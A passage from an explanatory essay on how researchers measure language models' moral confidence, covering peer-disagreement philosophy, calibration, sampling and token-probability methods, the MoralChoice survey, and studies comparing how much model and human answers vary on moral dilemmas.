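Checking confidence against the respondent's own answers on other occasions avoids the problem of choosing judges. The model in the example stated 80% confidence but kept its answer in seven of ten rewordings, so it looks slightly overconfident. Ten rewordings are too few to be sure. If the true rate were 80% and each rewording were an independent trial, the model would keep its answer seven times or fewer about 32% of the time.

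This standard rewards stubbornness, because a respondent who states 100% confidence and never changes their mind is perfectly calibrated, however bad their reasons. Asking again after reflection is more informative if the respondent has considered new arguments in the meantime, but a changed answer may then mean that the first one was poorly thought out, that the new arguments were misleading, or that the respondent made a mistake. A researcher therefore needs to know how often answers shift without new arguments. In the Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues, control participants only picked topics for the dilemma between their two answers, but still weakened 5.3% of their judgments.

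Predictions about people are easier to check. Researchers could ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose A. A single dilemma would be enough to show that an estimate of 65% was off by five points. But this is a factual question about opinion, so a model could answer it perfectly without favoring either option, much as an atheist could predict which sins a congregation will condemn. Accurately predicting where people disagree would be useful, but it would not show that a model has the right amount of moral doubt.

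### Does a 60 to 40 split justify 60% confidence?

One possible check on moral confidence is popular opinion. On this view, if 60% of people think A is right, we should be 60% confident that it is. Conciliationism gives this idea some support. It holds that you should become less confident when you find that an equally well-informed and capable person disagrees with you. Christensen gives the example of two friends who split restaurant bills and are equally good at mental arithmetic. If one calculates $43 each and the other $45, each should now think the other's answer about as likely as their own. Conciliationists ask people to judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so the first friend can't argue that the second must be wrong because the answer is $43.

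How many of our equals agree with us also matters. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, considers 100 such equals, or "peers". If they split evenly and we know nothing else, that should push us toward suspending judgment. If 70 agree with us and 30 don't, more confidence may be reasonable. She does not say our confidence should be 70%, and there is no general reason why it should be.

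To see why, suppose exactly one option is right, both are equally likely at the start, and each of the 100 people independently has a probability r of choosing the right one. After 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, the odds that A is right are:

(r / (1 − r))^(60 − 40)

| Each person's chance of being right (r) | Confidence in A after a 60 to 40 vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 60% |
| 51% | 69% |
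| 60% | more than 99.9% |

A 60 to 40 vote for an answer justifies 60% confidence in it only if each person is barely more likely to be right than a coin flip. If people are usually wrong about this kind of question, the vote is evidence against that answer.

The calculation also assumes that people make up their minds independently. Christensen imagines 117 people who disbelieve something that only four believe. Their number should worry the four, but much less if 116 of them took the word of the other one. A headcount leaves out how confident people are. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague independently arrived at 96%. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, but she should become more confident, because the colleague's reasoning confirms her own.

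Opponents of conciliationism argue that good reasons should count for more than the number of people who reject them. Christensen describes a case adapted from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Rita and Wayne study the same evidence, which supports 80% confidence in a claim. Rita arrives at 80% and Wayne, who reasons badly, at 20%. If they both move to 50%, the strength of the original evidence no longer seems to affect their conclusion. Christensen replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence, and that responding to it properly doesn't erase Wayne's earlier mistake. On this reply, a vote cannot settle how confident anyone should be overall, because the arguments for A and B also matter.

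Not everyone who disagrees with us is a peer. Vavova compares three people who reject your view of abortion. Ann shares your other moral views, Beth rejects many of them, and Clarisse is a homicidal sociopath who rejects them all. Ann's disagreement should trouble you most, because your shared views give you grounds for trusting her judgment, and you have no such grounds for trusting Clarisse's. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, adds that in ethics we often don't know what another person counts as evidence, so we can't easily tell whether they are a peer. Some apparently moral disputes are also really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime.

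These points limit how much a vote should move us, but if we ignore it altogether, we may lose some of the support for our own moral beliefs. *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* (2023) argues that much of our moral confidence rests on agreement with others, and that agreement can support a belief only if disagreement can also weaken it. Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too, which puts conciliationists in an awkward position. Christensen, who favors it, estimated that opinion was roughly evenly divided and concluded that he should not be very confident in it.

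A large majority can also be badly wrong. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriages between white and Black people, 94% disapproved and 4% approved. Anyone who based their confidence on those shares alone would have been about 96% sure that such marriages deserved disapproval. The poll was poor evidence partly because of Christensen's point about copied opinions. Most respondents had grown up with segregation, and many states still banned these marriages, so the 94% had not reached their view independently. By 2021, 94% approved, but this new majority doesn't prove the old one wrong, because the same reasoning would have proved the old one right in 1958. The case against the earlier view is that it denied people an important freedom because of their race.

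### Calibration with and without moral truth

That argument is easiest to make sense of if some moral claims are true whatever people think of them, which is the central idea of moral realism. Realists can give calibrated moral confidence its ordinary meaning, which is that 80% of the moral claims someone holds with 80% confidence are true. But they have no list of true moral claims to check that confidence against.

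Researchers can detect some errors in a model's moral confidence without an answer key. Suppose exactly one of two options is right in each of many dilemmas, and a model always gives 80% to one and 40% to the other. Those figures can't both be calibrated, because they add up to 120%. Realists could also use claims that almost nobody disputes, such as Vavova's examples that pain is bad and that we should take care of our children. A model that gave such claims only 60% would probably be underconfident. However, good calibration on easy questions would not show that a model's confidence was right on hard ones.

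The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* traces one argument against moral realism to the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that some people call good what others call bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Vavova distinguishes such a conclusion from skepticism about moral knowledge. A skeptic of the second kind may accept that there are moral truths but deny that we know them, whereas J. L. Mackie argued that there are no moral facts to know. If Mackie is right and every claim that an act is right or wrong is false, the calibrated confidence in each is zero. The best-calibrated language model would then be the one that stated the least confidence in its verdicts, whatever they were.

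Other anti-realists can make more use of the idea. For some relativists, a moral claim is true if it fits the standards of a particular society. Surveys of that society are then evidence about moral truth, although its standards may differ from the answers its members give on a given day. Some constructivists hold that what is right for a person depends on what they would accept after ideal reflection, so an answer that survives careful reflection is more likely to be correct. Expressivists think that moral judgments mainly express attitudes such as approval. On a simple version of that view, confidence is the firmness of an attitude, and the natural check is whether the attitude lasts. More sophisticated expressivists try to make sense of ordinary talk of moral truth and doubt, which would also give calibration a meaning closer to the realist's.

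## How is a language model's moral confidence measured?

Researchers measure a language model's moral confidence in five main ways. They read the probabilities it gives to possible answers, ask it the same question many times, ask it to state its confidence as a number, look for hedging words in its answers, or let it decline to choose.

| Method | What the researcher does | Result | Possible with closed models? |
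|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of each answer before the model gives one | A probability for each option | Only if the developer provides them |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | A choice distribution | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | A percentage | Yes |
| Hedging words | Lets the model answer freely and rates how tentative it sounds | A category or score | Yes |
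| Option to abstain | Adds an answer such as "I can't decide" | A rate of abstention | Yes |

Outsiders can send text to a closed model but can't download it. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues could not get token probabilities directly from two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, so they sampled each model's answers repeatedly instead.

### The probability of "yes"

Suppose the son in the first section asks a model, "Should I refuse to help my mother die?" A researcher who can read the model's probabilities for the next token doesn't need to draw an answer at all. In this invented example, the probabilities are:

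| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| Other tokens that mean yes, such as "yes" and "absolutely" | 0.06 |
| Tokens that mean no | 0.12 |
| "Perhaps", "probably" and similar | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.15 |

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider three rules for turning such token probabilities into a degree of confidence. If we count only "Yes", the model is 42% confident that the son should refuse. If we add the other tokens that mean yes, it is 48% confident. If we then divide by the total probability of all tokens that mean yes or no, it is 0.48 / 0.60 = 80% confident.

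Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The first ignores synonyms. The second lets irrelevant tokens lower the model's confidence, even though a small probability of "triangle" is no evidence that the son should assist. The third discards both "perhaps" and "triangle", although "perhaps" is a reasonable answer. They see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

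Researchers ranked the available options by probability because early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and often wrote text that was hard to interpret, according to *Look at the Text* (2024). Models with post-training usually write a usable answer, which may differ from the option with the highest score. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two and found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what such models wrote. It warns especially about sensitive questions, where a model is likely to refuse. For example, a model might give 90% to "I" (the start of "I can't answer that"), 9% to "A" and 1% to "B". A researcher who looks only at the two letters would conclude that the model is 90% confident in A, when it would almost always refuse to choose.

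### Asking a hundred times

Repeated sampling avoids some of these problems, because the researcher reads whole answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If 80 of 100 answers are "refuse", the estimated probability of that choice is 0.8. Entropy then expresses how spread out the answers are. For two options, one with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

- H(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit
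- H(0.8) = 0.258 + 0.464 ≈ 0.72 bits
- H(0.98) = 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14 bits

Entropy falls slowly at first as a model's choices move away from an even split between two options. A model that picks one option four times out of five still has nearly three quarters of the maximum entropy. Entropy also doesn't show which option the model favors, since H(0.2) equals H(0.8).

The result depends on how the software draws each token, as the first section showed for temperature. Another common setting, top-p sampling, restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If the model gives "refuse" 0.7 and "assist" 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 leaves only "refuse", so all 100 answers will be "refuse". Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no such restriction, because the answers then follow the probabilities the model learned in training.

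Small samples make a model look more consistent than it is. If its true probability of answering "refuse" is 0.8 and a researcher asks five times, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five answers will be "refuse" and the estimated entropy will be zero.

### Numbers, hedges and refusals

The quickest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but it may report 80% in one run and 60% in the next. Averaging many reports evens out this variation, but the average could still come from imitation. Keeling and Street quote researchers who warn that a model could be calibrated just by copying a calibrated person. A model's reports can also contradict one another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report confidence that obeys the basic rules of probability. The model in the last section that gave 80% to one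 option and 40% to the other would be an example.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never see a percentage, but will notice whether the reply sounds sure. To measure this, a researcher can let the model answer freely and have people or another model rate the text, as Chen and colleagues did with Reddit comments. However, one rater may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. Hedges can also express doubt about facts rather than morality. For example, "You should probably refuse if doctors can control her pain" partly expresses doubt about medicine. And a phrase such as "this is a deeply personal decision" may be a habit from post-training that the model uses before both firm and tentative verdicts.

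A researcher can give the model an explicit option to abstain, equivalent to the coin in the kidney studies, and count how often the model takes it. As with people, abstaining isn't always a sign of doubt. Scherrer and colleagues did not offer this option, but some models refused to answer anyway, and Claude v1.3 sometimes replied, "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer," which is a moral judgment and possibly a confident one. The wording of the option also matters, since "I can't decide", "both are equally good" and "a person should decide this" are different reasons not to choose.

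### MoralChoice, step by step

Scherrer and colleagues' survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as a driver deciding whether to wait for a pedestrian or run them over, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, including the mother's request. The researchers based the scenarios on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, among them "do not kill" and "do not break your promises".

GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and the researchers kept those in which a majority of three annotators agreed that one action was clearly better. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand and used them as examples for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which generated 2,000 drafts. They removed duplicates and unsuitable drafts themselves. Nobody polled people on which action was better in this set, so the survey can't show whether a model's uncertainty matches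 the level of human disagreement.

The six question forms mentioned in the first section come from three templates, each with the two actions in both orders. With "A/B", the researchers asked the model to answer with a letter; with "Repeat", to copy out the action it would take; and with "Compare", to answer yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other. They put each form to each of the 28 models ten times for a high-ambiguity scenario and five times for a low-ambiguity one.

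Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses action a in scenario x:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer s that expresses a choice of a

A model can refuse by giving the letter of that option or by writing "I refuse to assist in suicide", and both answers count as refusing. Since nobody can list every possible answer, the researchers sampled answers to estimate the action likelihood, which is the probability that the model chooses a given action. If a model refuses in eight of ten valid answers, its estimated likelihood of refusing is 0.8.

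The marginal action likelihood averages over the question forms:

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) p(z), summed over every form z in the set Z

Here p(z) is the weight of each form. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six equally, at 1/6. They point out that other weights could lead to different conclusions and that it is hard to know how a typical user would phrase the question.

Action entropy is the entropy of a model's choices under a single form, and marginal action entropy is the entropy of the averaged choices. In general, for any number of actions:

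H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the actions a

Finally, question-form consistency measures how similar the choices are from one form to another:

consistency = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄), summed over the six forms

In this formula, p_z is the choice distribution under form z and p̄ is the average of all six. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. With two actions, consistency is 1 if every form gives the same distribution and 0 if half the forms always produce one action and the rest always produce the other.

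Two imaginary models that receive the mother's request illustrate why both kinds of measure are needed. The decided model nearly always refuses under three of the forms and nearly always assists under the other three. The wavering model refuses half the time and assists half the time under every form.

| | Decided model | Wavering model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing, forms 1 to 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
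| Probability of refusing, forms 4 to 6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Marginal action likelihood of refusing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marginal action entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy within a form | 0.14 bits | 1 bit |
| Question-form consistency | 0.14 | 1 |

On average, the two models look equally uncertain. But for the decided model, 0.86 of the 1 bit of uncertainty comes from differences between the forms, and only 0.14 from variation within them.

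### What the 2023 survey found

Scherrer and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2023, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested. In low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the models usually chose the action that the annotators preferred. Six of the smallest were much less certain. Three of these, from OpenAI, were fairly decided within each form of the question but changed their answers between forms. The other three, from Google and the open research project BigScience, were more consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

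In high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain on average. Seven were not: six closed commercial models (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Claude Instant v1.1, and Google's PaLM 2) and Google's Flan-T5 XL. Their marginal action entropy averaged 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues compare to a split of about 80 to 20. But a model could also average 0.7 by splitting evenly on 70% of the dilemmas and choosing the same action every time on each of the rest.

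GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models also tended to agree with one another, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between the choices of every pair. All four strongly favored refusing the mother's request, with a marginal action likelihood of at least 75%. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm views that carried over to ambiguous cases, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. The commercial models also differed from the others in size and training data.

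How the survey handled failures to answer also affects these results. The researchers instructed models not to begin with "I cannot" and dropped invalid answers from the calculation. Suppose a model declines to answer nine times out of ten under one question form and chooses to refuse the mother's request the other time. Its action likelihood for refusing is then 1 and its entropy is 0, so it looks completely certain. If it declines to answer the tenth time too, the rules assign a likelihood of 0.5, and it looks completely uncertain.

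### Why the methods disagree

Different measures of a model's moral confidence can give different results even if all of them are accurate. For example, a model might give "refuse" a probability of 99% just before it states its verdict, but choose "refuse" in only 60 of 100 runs. The same model might report 70% confidence, write "there is no easy answer" when it can reply freely, and usually abstain when allowed to.

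Part of the difference comes from the answer format. A model that would normally write "it depends" can't do so if the only permitted answers are A and B. If it then chooses A 95% of the time, this shows which way it leans when it has to choose, but very little about whether it would take a side in an ordinary conversation.

The order of the options can distort token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 when it is option A and 0.5 when it is option B. Testing only one order would make the model look either confident or undecided. The average of 0.7 is a fairer summary, though it describes neither case. *My Answer is C* found that first-token probabilities favored particular option positions or labels more than written answers did, and were more sensitive to the prompt format. Token probabilities and written answers could therefore give different results for the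 same question.

The gap between 99% and 60 out of 100 is typical of what can happen with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In 60 runs its reasoning may end with "so I should refuse", and in the other 40 with "so I should help her". By the time the model reaches the verdict, the preceding text has all but settled it, and the final token may have a probability of 99% in either case. To estimate how likely the model was to refuse when it first read the question, a researcher has to repeat the reasoning many times:

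0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

Scoring the first token of the whole reply doesn't solve the problem, because that token may only be the start of a stock phrase. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows this with school math problems. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to begin with less likely tokens, it still solved nearly as many problems. The high probability mostly reflected how the model usually began its replies, and was little help in predicting whether its answer would be right.

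### Are these numbers degrees of belief?

MacAskill and colleagues describe people as having degrees of belief in moral claims. Keeling and Street ask whether language models have degrees of belief in anything. They argue that researchers who describe a model as 80% confident usually mean it literally. Some of these researchers worry that a model might imitate a calibrated person without reporting its own confidence, and there would be little point in worrying about this if they were speaking figuratively.

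Behaviorists define a degree of belief as a number that an observer derives from a pattern of consistent choices, while mentalists define it as a real mental state that helps cause those choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers have the mentalist sense in mind, since the researchers expect a model's confidence to explain something about how the model works.

Some researchers consider it plausible that language models hold beliefs with varying strength, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because it is trained to produce text like that of people who do have beliefs. Its abilities are more suggestive. For example, a model that finds its way around a simulated building and then describes the layout may have something like beliefs about where things are, or it may just rely on statistical patterns in language. Researchers have also trained small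 networks, called probes, to read a model's internal activity and predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that the model contains information about truth, but not that it holds this information as a belief, let alone a belief of a certain strength.

Even if models have degrees of belief, our methods might fail to measure them. Keeling and Street regard repeated sampling as the most promising of the three methods they examine, if researchers use suitable settings. But they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of a model's answers match its degree of belief.

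Other philosophers are less cautious. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Cappelen and Dever's argument that we are justified in saying that a model answers questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. They also describe a stricter test from Herrmann and Levinstein, who would count an internal state as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is logically consistent, can be read the same way across subjects, and guides what the model does. The first condition is hard to apply to moral beliefs, because researchers have no agreed list of moral truths for the state to track.

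Evidence on consistency is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, departing from standard probability theory. People are inconsistent too, as the repeated kidney decisions showed, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

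*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs. It starts from a view closer to behaviorism, that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it does. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

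They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For decisions with a known threshold τ, one version of their formula is:

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). The values α and β describe how a model turns belief into action. A large β means the model almost always acts when z is above the threshold. Suppose a doctor says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above one third. With α = 0 and β = 4, a model with z = 0.5 would recommend the test about 94% of the time, and one with z = 0.2 about 6% of the time.

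Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by estimating z from some of a model's outputs and using it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes well, scoring between about 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure that extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Weaker models' outputs were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

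These results also give some support to stated confidence. In capable models, stated probabilities measured z fairly well, which is more encouraging than Keeling and Street's argument might suggest. In some weaker models, stated probabilities and bets seemed to reflect the same underlying number on different scales. Such a model might say 60% and turn down a bet that is attractive at 60%, yet still be following one belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed meaningfully while a model reasoned, so a belief may be specific to one run and not hold for the model in general.

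All three of their tasks concern facts. A patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, so a bet on the diagnosis can be settled, and it makes sense to offer the model one. Nobody could settle a bet on whether the son should refuse his mother's request. Researchers could still test whether one number predicts a model's verdict, stated confidence, hedging and willingness to abstain. If it does, moral confidence would be useful for predicting what the model does, though a mentalist could still ask whether anything inside the model corresponds to that number.

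## Do models' answers vary where people disagree?

A language model's answers to a dilemma usually vary much less than people's do, even when the dilemma divides people evenly. MoralChoice, the survey in the last section, had no human votes on its hard dilemmas, so it could not show this. Two later studies collected human and model answers to the same cases, the first using personal conflicts from Reddit and the second using everyday requests for advice.

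### 1,618 personal conflicts

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) started with 22,451 posts from the forum that Chen and colleagues also used, where people ask whether they are at fault in a conflict. In one post, a father of two doesn't want to help pay for his brother's graduate school, although he could afford to. Commenters give a verdict and their reasons. The researchers kept only the two most common verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault".

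Raw posts would make a poor test because models train on Reddit, may have memorized the discussion, and tend to favor the writer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' answers and the commenters' (lower means closer) was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the writer, but over 0.35 when more than 90% blamed the writer. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral terms, and kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that the model never identified as forum material in three checks. With those rewrites, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

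This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. The researchers asked ten models whether the behavior was acceptable, as many times per dilemma as there were human judgments. They then calculated the distributional gap, which is the difference between how often people and models answered that the behavior was acceptable.

| Source of the answers | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
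|---|---|---|
| Panel of all the models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Four models from other developers | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

At temperature 1, Russo and colleagues report an overall gap of 0.25 for the OpenAI models and 0.28 for Claude. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel, in which each answer came from a randomly chosen model. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, and Russo and colleagues add in their 2025 version that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

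The human data also have weaknesses. Commenters choose which posts to answer, and people with no clear opinion can scroll past, so the votes probably understate indecision. Most commenters on an English-language forum share a broadly Western culture, and the few posts left after filtering may not be typical even of Reddit. The two versions of the paper also report different vote shares. In the 2025 version, commenters found the writer not at fault in 63% of comments and at fault in 27%, while the published version reverses these figures.

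### What would a perfectly consistent model score?

Suppose a model gives the majority answer every time. If c is the consensus level, a share c of people and all of the model's answers choose that option:

gap = 1 − c

A model that always gives the majority answer has a gap of 0.1 when 90% of people agree, and its gap grows steadily to 0.5 as people approach an even split. A model that always gives the minority answer has a gap of c, the share of people in the majority, which is also 0.5 at an even split. So any model that never changes its answer has a gap of 0.5 on evenly split dilemmas. We should therefore expect the gap to grow with disagreement even if a model simply gives the majority answer every time.

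To see how much of the result this explains, let q be the share of a model's answers that match the majority:

gap = |c − q|

Russo and colleagues' dilemmas fall almost equally into five bands of consensus, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, we can calculate scores for hypothetical models and compare them with those of the real ones. We derive the real models' figures for the other four bands from their overall averages, assuming that "most divided" means the lowest band.

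| Model | Most divided band | Other four bands | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gives the majority answer 90% of the time | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gives the majority answer 75% of the time | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI models | about 0.34 | about 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Panel of models | about 0.30 | about 0.20 | 0.22 |

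The overall average is a poor measure of whether a model's answers vary where people disagree. A model that always gives the majority answer and one that tosses a coin both score 0.25, the same as the OpenAI models. A model that gives the majority answer three times in four on every dilemma would score better than every model in the study, even though its answers would vary as much on easy dilemmas as on hard ones.

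In the most divided band, the OpenAI models had a gap of 0.34. A completely consistent model would have a gap of 0.45, so their answers did vary somewhat. A model that gave the majority answer 90% of the time would have a similar gap in this band, but a gap of only 0.13 on the other dilemmas, where the OpenAI models had about 0.23. The OpenAI models must have favored the minority answer on some of those dilemmas, or given mixed answers where most people agreed. So consistency can explain why the gap grows with disagreement, but not why it was this large on the other dilemmas.

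The scores at temperature 0 support this. A model at that setting gives nearly the same answer every time, so its gap on each dilemma should be close to 1 − c if it sides with the majority and c if it sides with the minority. Siding with the minority therefore adds 2c − 1 to the gap, an average of 0.5 across these dilemmas. A model that always sided with the majority would have an average gap of 0.25. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.34, which is 0.09 higher, so it took the minority side on about 18% of the dilemmas (0.09 / 0.5) if those were spread evenly across close and lopsided votes, and on more if they were mostly close votes.

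### Twenty-five models give advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, directly measured how much each model's answers varied. For their test, STAR, they took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into requests for advice. Each request has one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. For example, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as afraid. Three people checked each request, and 2,262 passed.

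Ten people then said which action was better in each scenario. The researchers asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario at a temperature of 1, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended. Agreement, like the consensus level, is the share of answers that favored the more popular action.

Where people split about evenly, a single model's answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Average agreement could therefore rise by less than nine points between the scenarios that divided people most and those on which everyone agreed, whereas human agreement rises from 50% to 100%. This makes a model's consistency almost useless as a sign that people disagree. At an even split, 91% agreement also means a distributional gap of about 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.5.

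Different models usually gave the same advice as well. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Agreement among the ten never fell below 83%, however divided people were. If the answers had been coin tosses, agreement would have averaged only 62%. Results were similar with one model per developer.

But when 80 to 90% of people agreed on an action, even the strongest models recommended it in only about 80 to 85% of scenarios. Nine in ten people thought the frightened manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. In another scenario, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

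STAR is only partly about morality. Booking the Iceland trip, for example, would be rash but hardly immoral. The scenarios come from personality questionnaires, so many are about what is wise or comfortable, and the results may not apply to moral questions such as whether to help a dying parent.

Ten people are also too few to measure a split precisely. They would divide five to five about 25% of the time if the population were evenly split, and 20% of the time if it were split 60 to 40. So some scenarios that looked evenly split have a real majority. People could also answer that the two actions were about the same, which counted as half a vote for each. If all ten did so, the scenario would look evenly split although nobody disagreed. This probably matters little, because only 7% of answers were neutral and leaving them out did not change the main conclusions.

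A more serious limit is that the models were told to reply in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. Without this instruction, most of them often said that both actions were reasonable. STAR therefore measures how consistently models choose when a user insists on a choice, and leaves to future work how often they would express doubt if allowed to.

### Other tests, including newer models

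The same pattern appears in other moral tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Takemoto (2024) that gave models the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Larger models mostly shared people's preferences but applied them almost without exception. People spared the young in about three out of four decisions, whereas a model that exaggerated this preference would spare them nearly every time.

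*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the share of choices close to an even split was 0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT series. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, came closest to people at 0.5. Some other small models, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, also looked undecided, but they agreed with people so rarely that their variation was probably noise, which is no guide to where people disagree.

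More recent models still differ considerably in how consistently they answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) had eight models answer on a seven-point scale and recorded the probability of each model's most likely answer. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max were among the most consistent, while the probability for DeepSeek-V3.2 was only about 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98, but its most likely answers were spread evenly across the seven points. A model can be consistent without being extreme. If it answers "4" every time, it is choosing the middle of the scale, where an undecided person might also place the case.

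Models' answers can also vary less than people's on non-moral questions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various conclusions were, and Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on every item. Raising the temperature didn't fix this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's. Gemini 3 reasoned longer, on average, about the items on which people disagreed more, although the spread of its answers did not track that disagreement. People in the kidney experiments were also slower when their answers were less stable, but a longer chain of reasoning may only mean that a problem is complicated.

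### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used software to find the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 groups, such as autonomy, honesty and loyalty. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned and only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's.

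This may help explain the models' consistency. If a model's answers nearly always put autonomy first, it will tend to tell the reluctant brother that his money is his own. If they sometimes put family first, it might tell him to pay. However, the comparison is between a few models, all told to be concise, and thousands of commenters who wrote as they pleased, so we would expect the commenters as a group to mention more values even if no individual commenter considered a wider range of values than a model did.

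Other evidence suggests that models' reasons differ from people's but are not always narrower. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 moral cases. Models often matched the majority verdict while weighing considerations such as harm, promises and what people deserve differently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that only people raised with those that only models raised. Consequences, harm and benefit made up a larger share of the human-only considerations, and practical wisdom and framing made up a larger share of the model-only ones. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examined options beyond the two that a dilemma offers, and found that models' values were not consistently more concentrated than people's. In dilemmas about giving advice, the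 two most common values made up 40% of the total for people, 45% for GPT-5 and 32% for Claude 4.5.

### Drawing values at random

If a narrow set of values makes a model's verdicts too uniform, giving it different values each time might help. Russo and colleagues tested this with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. They count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations.
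2. They adjust these frequencies for the topic of the dilemma, since people may bring up different values in a family dispute than in a quarrel at work.
3. For each answer they need, they draw a few values at random from these frequencies and give each a weight.
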